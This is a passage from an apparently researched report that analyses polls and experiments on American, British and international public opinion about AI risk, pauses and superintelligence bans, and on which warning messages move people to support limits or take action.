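In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Addressing these two worries takes partly different policies. For example, restricting who may use a powerful system helps against criminals, but does little if people cannot control the system itself.

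The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, put a milder question to 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. According to the Associated Press's own account, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026), about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. So the race with China, which politicians often give as the reason not to slow down, seems to matter less to the public than control does. However, AP-NORC had people rate each priority separately, so nobody had to choose between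 them.

Polls that ask only for support or opposition tend to produce larger majorities for stricter rules. On 10 September, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) that 68% of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill combines a pause on AI with a ban on superintelligence. Because there is one figure for both, we can't tell how many people would support the ban alone, or whether they would have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one. Some voters may also have supported the bill simply because they like Sanders.

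Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked a cleaner question in a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. It defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

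The missing middle option may not explain the whole gap between Bryson Gillette's 58% and Quinnipiac's 30%, because Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence. A person could consistently want companies to develop powerful AI slowly and never build a superintelligence. That person would count as a moderate in Quinnipiac's poll and an opponent in Bryson Gillette's.

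*FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, provides better evidence for the effect of asking separate questions. Nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. These add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have approved of anything that sounded cautious. Support for a pause would very probably have been lower if they had been forced to choose, as in Quinnipiac's poll.

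People's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster suggests can't explain all of the opposition to superintelligence. An older poll, covered in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, asked people whether they agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Sixty-three percent agreed, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. That tendency would have inflated support for a limit in this poll, but voters in the Bryson Gillette survey had to oppose something to favour a limit, and 58% still did. This is fairly good evidence that a real majority dislikes the idea, though the 21% who said they didn't know may have been more candid than the other respondents in either poll.

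### How much the wording matters

The best-known dispute over wording concerns an April 2023 poll in which YouGov asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI development. One version of the question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter in favour, without mentioning any opposition. Critics said this pushed people towards supporting a pause. Across three versions of the question, 58–61% supported a pause and 19–23% opposed it.

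Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the exercise later that month with 2,444 adults. Its question referred only to "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. Support fell to 51% and opposition rose to 25%, with 20% neutral. The critics seem to have been right about the direction of the effect, but it was modest, and YouGov's failure to mention opponents may not explain it. One of YouGov's three versions included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still supported the pause. Rethink Priorities also recruited respondents through a different website, so some of the gap may come from differences in the respondents rather than the wording.

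Answers to questions about extinction depend far more on wording. In YouGov's 2023 poll, which set no time limit, 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. In the same month, Rethink Priorities used time limits and different answer options, and only 9% thought this at least moderately likely within ten years, or 22% within fifty. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. Selective quotation from these two polls could make the public seem either terrified or unconcerned.

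Polls on how people feel about AI can produce very different results. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked separately about excitement and concern, and found 35% excited and 80% concerned. That same month Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported on a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, in which 40% were excited, 23% were concerned and 35% felt both. Counting those who felt both, 75% of Fathom's respondents were at least partly excited, more than twice Quinnipiac's figure. The samples also differed, so wording may not be the only reason for the 40-point gap, but a difference that large is a reason not to rely on any single poll about mood.

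Survey questions also differ in whether they mention a policy's downsides. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Slower development isn't much of a sacrifice, though, for the majority who already think AI is moving too fast. A better test would be a downside they mind, such as higher prices or a later cure for a disease. Fathom's respondents also wanted guardrails but resisted some of the trade-offs.

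### Britain and other countries

Much of the polling on superintelligence is American. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide one of the most useful sources for other countries. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, Brazil, India, China and South Africa, with at least 2,000 adults in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

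The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two hypothetical proposals shown side by side. Each proposal either promoted innovation or protected safety, gave authority to governments or to technology companies, and worked at a national or an international level. Varying these features let the researchers estimate how much each one affected the choice. Making respondents choose also partly addresses a problem with ordinary polls, in which people can approve of everything. Before choosing, respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing or in war.

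Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals aimed at safety than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). Their preferences for government over company authority and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as strong. People who saw AI as risky and unpredictable leaned more strongly towards safety, while left-right ideology made no difference to respondents' choices. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, the group most lawmakers come from, leaned towards safety less than others did.

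Respondents in Britain, China and the US were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI at all. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the US, and more modest in India. Britons and Germans favoured government over company authority and international over national rules. Chinese respondents strongly supported regulation, but their preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). These findings are compatible because a person can want the state to regulate AI in order to speed up its development.

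Chinese respondents preferred national over international rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This is awkward for campaigners who want a worldwide halt, because an agreement would need those two countries most. But the experiment concerned rules for using AI at work, in policing and in war, and respondents did not have to consider a system that could escape human control. We can't infer from it whether people in China or Britain would support limits on developing superintelligence.

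### Who trusts the companies?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% trusted them a lot, 21% some, 29% not much, and 45% not at all. This distrust makes it hard for the companies' leaders to reassure the public by promising to be careful. It may also weaken their warnings about AI, if people hear them as advertising.

Trust is also low in businesses that use AI, most of which don't build it. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

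People who distrust companies don't necessarily trust government. In a Fox News poll of voters from December 2025, men and people over 65 wanted Congress to take control of AI development, but women and younger voters preferred the industry to monitor itself. When asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, the Future of Life Institute's respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest. Technology companies came fourth, higher than Quinnipiac's figures might suggest. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, so dislike of the companies alone doesn't seem to explain why people want rules.

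### Did opinion change after September 2026?

There is little sign that public opinion changed suddenly after the widely reported warnings from AI company insiders in September 2026, though pollsters asked only a few of the same questions before and after. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so the two-point drop could easily be chance.

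The larger change had come earlier. In April 2025 only 44% had expected more harm than good, so the figure rose by 11 points in the eleven months before March 2026. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. Other trends also predate the warnings:

- Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) tracks a choice between two statements since 2020. The share choosing the one about AI's "tremendous potential" fell from about 52% to 43%, and the share choosing the one about significant risks, such as job loss and data abuse, rose from about 33% to 49%.
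- Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. By then 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks, against 25% who wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.
- Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years before.

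AP-NORC's figure of 64% for "too quickly" is close to the 63% that Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February, but the two questions probably aren't comparable. Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, and 16% did, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its respondents. Among the people in Pew's survey who picked one of the three speeds, 75% chose "too quickly". Comparing the surveys therefore suggests that concern about speed either stayed level or fell by about ten points, depending on how we treat the unsure, and a fall would be strange after a month of alarming news.

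Questions about daily life may also miss concern about human survival. A person can become convinced that a future AI system might kill everyone and still expect today's chatbots to be useful at work. Quinnipiac's March release reported concern about AI in general but not about human survival, so its 73% in September can't be compared directly with a March figure. The nearest comparison is a 2023 YouGov poll, in which 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Quinnipiac's figures were higher, at 38% and 35%. However, Quinnipiac's phrase "potentially threaten human survival" is weaker than "end the human race", and a difference over more than three years can't be attributed to one month.

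Even if two polls asked identical questions and found a large change in the answers, that wouldn't show that the warnings caused it. Between March and September, AI systems became more capable, people worried about their jobs, and data centres became an issue in the midterm campaigns. Donald Trump also argued publicly against slowing down. Nearly everyone could see the same news, so there is no group of Americans who missed it to compare with. If average opinion stayed the same, that wouldn't prove the warnings had no effect either, since they may have worried some people while Trump's response reassured others.

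Party loyalty may play a part. Rutgers found that Democrats were more confident than Republicans in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. By September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, but it seems unlikely that Democrats became so much more worried only because they had learned more about the technology. Some may have been reacting to who was in the White House.

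The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey is better designed to measure change because it returns to the same people. Its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in February and March. Both rounds ended before the September warnings, so researchers would need another round to find out who changed their minds afterward, and a survey experiment to find out why.

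### How much do voters care?

Very few voters consider AI the country's most important problem. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose artificial intelligence as the biggest issue from a long list, and another 3% made it their second choice. The cost of living was the first choice of 29% and the first or second choice of 46%. AI ranked below crime and about level with taxes and drug abuse.

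These figures probably understate how much AI affects people's votes, because the list had separate entries for concerns that AI contributes to. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about AI, mainly fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. He might well have picked "jobs and the economy", which 23% of Puck's respondents put first or second. The list had no such alternative for people who fear extinction, so nearly all of them would have had to choose AI. The share of voters whose top issue in June was extinction risk is therefore very unlikely to have been much above 1%.

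June was also before the September warnings, and the issue may have become somewhat more important to voters since. Mousicos suggested a week before the midterms that fear of AI could influence who controls Congress. That is possible in a close race, but 58% opposition to superintelligence is not evidence that the issue matters much to voters. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, at a time when about half supported a pause.

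A voter whose top issue is AI also has no obvious party to choose. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

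## Do warnings change support for limiting AI?

People who are warned about advanced AI usually become somewhat more worried about it. Researchers know much less about whether they also become more willing to limit its development, because most studies of warnings measured only belief in the danger. An ordinary survey can't show whether warnings change support for limits. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, uses answers from 1,099 Americans in 2023 to relate trust and perceived risk to support for slowing down AI or banning some advanced forms of it. Even if worried people favour limits, the worry may not be the reason, since someone who dislikes technology companies might both believe the warnings and want to restrain the companies.

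### Before and after a warning

Two of the earliest tests came from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of threats to human survival. In the first, Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online and showed each a news article or video about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before to 20.3% afterwards.

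In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran a follow-up survey on policy. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The group showed 300 Americans, in groups of 50, an item from a news outlet such as CNN, *Time* or Fox News, and asked them before and after whether AI labs should pause. The share answering "yes" rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government-imposed pause if the labs didn't act quickly rose from 22% to 35%. People also said they would be more likely to vote in a referendum on the question.

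A rise of 15 percentage points is large, and the question concerned a real limit on development. But several of the items argued for the pause as well as warning about AI. Support for a pause by the labs was highest, at 54%, after two of these items. In one, Stuart Russell argued on CNN that AI experiments had to be paused. In the other, Gary Marcus, who doesn't think AI will kill everyone, argued on CNBC for a six-month pause. The Fox News items were an article about a warning that AI could wipe out humanity and a video of the White House responding to concerns, and one of them lowered the share of "yes" answers. So the study may mostly show that people favour a pause after hearing an argument for one, which is less surprising than finding that fear of extinction makes them favour it. With 50 people per item, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, so this comparison between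 items is also uncertain.

The sample also leaned politically toward Joe Biden. A reader of the write-up pointed out that 74% of the people on Prolific, the recruitment website, had voted for him over Donald Trump. The result is also mostly out of date. The pause never happened, the systems it would have delayed are obsolete, and many Americans who had never heard the extinction argument in April 2023 have probably heard it since.

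Noah Wilson, who wants to spread accessible material about AI safety, ran a pilot study with a three-minute article on superintelligence. He reports that 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This wording suggests that readers judged their own change. If so, the figures are weak evidence, because people may say an article influenced them just to be polite.

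### What the Harvard figures can show

The audience's average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026, but his arguments may not have caused all of the increase.

The first difficulty is that the audience already put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% before Soares spoke. A person who starts at 5%, like the median AI researcher, may respond very differently. Kestin and Soares also report that 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey did not complete the second, so the main analysis left them out. If those 40 people had not changed their minds at all, the average rise among the 129 would have been about 4.4 points. If some of them left because the talk irritated them, the rise would have been smaller still.

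The same talk might move an ordinary audience more than this self-selected one, though. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for people who had heard a great deal, and most of the public probably resembles the first group. But that group had only 15 people, and they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they may have been unusually open to persuasion. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just been surprised might well say they had known little.

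The second difficulty is that there was no comparison group. Suppose the organisers had sent a random half of the audience to a different lecture and given everyone the same two surveys. If the people at the other lecture had raised their estimates by 3 points, perhaps because the first survey had set them thinking, then only 3.4 of the 6.4 points would be due to Soares's talk. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the actual increase the talk caused.

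The answer format adds noise. Attendees chose ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the analysis used the midpoint of each range. Someone who believed 60% all evening could tick the lower range before the talk and the higher one afterwards, which would count as a 20-point rise. But this noise should move people up and down equally often, and nearly five times as many people went up as down. Either the arguments or social pressure in the room must have pushed the answers upwards.

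Neither survey asked whether governments should limit AI development, so the event provides no evidence on that question. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates did rise, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as a sign of greater clarity. It could equally be a sign of overconfidence, since an hour is a short time to become sure about a question that divides experts.

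### Experiments with a comparison group

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The three experiments took place in 2024 and had 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them before they collected the data. They randomly assigned each participant to read five headlines with opening lines about AI causing extinction, its present-day harms or its benefits, or to read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

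The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. That is roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in the third experiment, where the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The effect on belief looks real but small. They also asked about a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, about support for AI policies, but the main text of their article covers only beliefs.

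Better evidence on policy comes from an experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some people then read a mock news article of about 400 words, either on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education or on how it would damage them. People who read about the risks rated the importance of federal regulation 0.21 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who read only the definition. Their support for further AI development was 0.67 points lower. They also agreed more strongly that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications. The article on benefits raised support for development by 0.24 points and had no detectable effect on support for regulation.

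The bad news reduced enthusiasm for AI about three times as much as it increased demand for rules, perhaps in part because many people already wanted regulation and their support could not rise much. The article also mostly described everyday risks, such as surveillance and lost writing skills, and a warning about extinction might have a different effect.

The design is also flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to skim. The remaining readers were therefore probably more attentive than the comparison group. The write-up also gives the same numbers, 0.67 and 0.24, for two different questions, whether people support AI development and whether they think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. That could be a coincidence or a copying error.

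A one-sentence warning had even less effect in an earlier experiment. Among Americans who read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message.

Few randomised experiments have measured support for pausing AI. One asked 1,200 Americans about a six-month pause, and frightening messages about extinction had the clearest positive effect on support. There may be no published experiment from 2026 that measures support for a pause or a prohibition. The nearest is *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial that Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered in June. They planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology replacing or assisting workers and then ask about AI regulation, among other things. The registry lists no results, and the videos are about jobs rather than loss of control over AI.

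The randomised effect on support for regulation amounted to about one person in five moving one step on a seven-step scale. This seems much smaller than the 15-point jump in support for a pause in 2023, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions and texts were different. A good part of the 15-point jump probably came from the lack of a comparison group and from showing people the case for the policy they were asked about.

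### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. This is called the distraction hypothesis. Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that people should focus on AI's real harms instead of hype about the end of humanity. They wanted policy to be based on sound research, and complained that too much AI research comes from company labs or industry-funded academics.

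*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from addressing present harms by increasing hype and investment and making technology executives more prominent in the debate. The paper gives reasons to doubt several of these steps. The release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, in which case the worry didn't cause the investment. More investment also doesn't necessarily mean less concern about harm, and companies have their own reasons to worry about scandals that damage their brands. However, according to the paper, executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could be a distraction.

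Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading headlines about AI causing extinction makes people less concerned about its present harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. But in the second, they thought present harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that just missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). A larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Even after reading about extinction, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses.

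Hoes and Gilardi's study tests only part of the distraction hypothesis, because a person can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question. Answering it would require counting bills, hearings and grants rather than running another questionnaire.

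### Using AI instead of reading about it

Using AI also seems to shift people's opinions of it, but in the opposite direction from warnings. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to do three office-style tasks either with or without ChatGPT: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text.

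The people who used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity, or that the government should limit the use of some forms of it. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, yet they were more supportive of government-provided training and placed themselves further to the left. This may be because they expected to benefit from AI but thought other people might not.

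Getting help with an email teaches someone that a chatbot is useful, but very little about whether people could control a superintelligence, so the users' views of the risk aren't necessarily right. Warnings about extinction, meanwhile, usually leave out what people would give up by stopping AI development.

The experiment also used the ChatGPT of July 2023, which couldn't work alone for hours on a software project as AI agents now do. Watching an agent do that might impress people or unnerve them. Americans have become more pessimistic about AI since 2023, even though far more of them use it. Either the reassuring effect of using AI wears off, or other things have outweighed it.

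### From believing in a risk to wanting limits

Research on other risks suggests that it is easier to make people feel a danger than to change which policies they support. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI assistant about how a policy failure would affect their lives. In one experiment (1,007 participants), the story was about cuts to science funding delaying their appointment with a medical specialist. In the other (894 participants), it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day.

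In the two experiments, participants felt 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations closer to the risk than people who wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. An effect of 0.80 would put a typical participant above roughly 79% of the comparison group. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger change on satellites because the subject is less polarising, though they also asked better questions about it in the second experiment. If polarisation explains the difference, warnings about AI may raise support for policies less as Democrats and Republicans grow further apart on the issue.

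Automation provides a closer comparison. Haslberger and colleagues describe studies by Zhang (2022) in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk to jobs but not their policy preferences. They also describe an experiment by Gallego and colleagues (2022) in which such information increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that warnings might build support for a slowdown more easily than for other policies.

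Some people want rules on AI without fearing a catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. In the first round, participants backed six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included government testing and a "kill switch", but not a pause or ban on building more capable AI. This finding is only suggestive, because Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for guardrails and had no comparison group.

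The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most respondents preferred measures for safe deployment to a ban or no rules. If people already support safety rules before hearing a warning, the warning can't add much support. It could change more minds about a ban, but researchers have mostly not studied that question.

### When people also hear the other side

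Four polls by the research group AI Impacts suggest that counterarguments can reverse the effect of a warning. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the polls as "small and scrappy". About 570 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. In the first round, where every argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 times.

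AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, but a short written argument still barely changed the average estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rose by about 1.3%.

AI Impacts didn't randomly assign participants to see counterarguments, but compared different rounds of polling. The answers were also erratic. One participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts had also included a dummy argument, introduced as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It did worse at raising estimates, but not by enough to stand out from the real arguments. Researchers can't detect this sort of noise if they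 only question people before and after they see an argument.

At Harvard, estimates rose even though the audience also heard objections. The two results may be compatible, because Soares was there to answer each objection, while the counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll came last, with no reply. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel the effect of merely seeing that an objection exists. The Harvard audience had also come to hear Soares, whereas the poll respondents were unfamiliar with the subject and were paid to answer questions.

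The closest thing to a test of how balanced material affects policy views is a comparison of the YouGov and Rethink Priorities polls from April 2023. Mentioning that some technology leaders disagreed seemed to lower support for a pause only modestly. The evidence overall suggests that one-sided material exaggerates how much a better-informed public would change its views. It is too limited to show whether balanced material would raise support for limits by a smaller amount, leave it unchanged or reduce it.

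### Do the effects last?

None of these studies surveyed people again weeks later to see whether a warning about AI still affected their views. In the first of the 2023 studies, Georgiadis said she had not investigated how long the effect lasted, but that in previous research about half of such effects tended to persist. If that held for support for the pause, a 15-point rise would shrink to seven or eight points. That estimate isn't reliable, because the rule comes from research on other subjects and the 15-point figure was too high to begin with.

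Repeating a message doesn't guarantee a lasting change either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI assistant argued a position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to every citizen. After eight weeks, participants' political views had changed little. Warnings about AI might have more effect, because fewer people have firm opinions about superintelligence than about government payments. For the same reason, a reassuring speech or a useful new product might undo that effect just as quickly.

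A single experiment could answer most of these questions. Researchers would randomly give people the warning, the case against it, both or neither. They would then ask whether people support a pause and whether they support a prohibition, stating the costs of each, and ask the same people again a month later.

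## Which messages about AI risk move people most?

In recent tests, messages about jobs, children or the environment made people more willing to act on AI than messages about human extinction did. Willingness to act is different from support for limits on development, though. In an older experiment, the most frightening article about extinction raised support for a pause the most.

### Jobs first, extinction last

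*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risk.

They scored the messages using maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number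 of times it appeared. A message picked as most compelling 1,050 times and least compelling 700 times in 3,500 appearances would score 0.1.

This method prevents people from giving every message top marks, as they often do on rating scales. But every question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores average about zero whatever people think of the messages. The ranking could look the same if all 18 were very persuasive or if none were, so even the theme that comes last may still move people.

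Messages about jobs ranked as the most persuasive, which the researchers attributed partly to inflation and the rising cost of living. Messages about children ranked second, and the three on that theme scored most consistently. In focus groups, people kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide and whose families blame AI chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents tended to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score. A single sentence could also change a theme's average. Mental health would have averaged zero without one unpopular line about an AI therapist.

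Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract is slightly too strong in saying it did worst "across all demographics". People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, even though many of them have retired. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

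The scores are best understood as a measure of how engaging each message is compared with the others. They don't measure support for any policy, since a person who picked a message about jobs might want slower AI development, a tax on automation or free retraining. They also don't measure action, because respondents only predicted what would move them. The focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions for jobs, the winning theme. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

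### From concern to action

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wanted to measure action as well. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. In March 2026 the organisation ran a preregistered, randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act.

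*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports an index of willingness to act on which environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores aren't the percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Signatures are better evidence than a prediction, but the essay doesn't break them down by harm, so we can't tell whether people who read about extinction signed less often.

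Messages about extinction ranked last in both countries, which makes that result more credible. The top of the ranking was less consistent. Messages about jobs ranked first in the United States but well behind environmental messages in Britain, and the American test had no environmental messages. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found the greatest concern about AI-enabled warfare, and concludes that warfare is the issue most likely to prompt protest. The index suggests that the harm that worries people most may not be the one most likely to mobilise them.

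### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers:

1. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss or avoid the message. Psychologists call this terror management theory.
2. People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which few people would guess, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress feel unrealistic.
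3. People remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The message test didn't measure any of these barriers, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI. The first barrier also fits their results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction are about mass death too, yet they scored higher than messages about existential risk. The researchers discuss a similar problem, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear war. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. Their reply supports the third barrier but weakens the case for the first, since those viewers engaged with the film despite its reminders of death.

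A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe the warning or have more urgent worries. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports an early survey of people who rejected the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). About 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 9% said AI would stay under human control. Many others thought different threats were more pressing. People don't always know their own reasons, but the distinction matters because campaigners need better arguments to address disbelief and a gentler tone to address a fear of death.

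### Which people might respond

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for groups that would be easy to mobilise. They used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). For each of 15 questions, respondents placed themselves between two opposing statements. The researchers combined overlapping questions into a smaller set of scales, then used a statistical model to sort people with similar answers into 20 groups. They picked out five groups that were concerned about AI and had a habit of civic action, and they describe two of these in the paper.

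"Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are educated, politically active and keen users of AI. They are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are older, wealthier and socially progressive. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs, and 60% think there is too little AI regulation. They vote and sign petitions more than most people.

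The paper calls these two groups particularly receptive to messages about everyday harms but reports no message scores for either. The researchers chose the groups because their members were already worried and active. That may make them good recruits for a campaign, but it doesn't show that any message would change their minds.

### Fear, hope and whether rules can work

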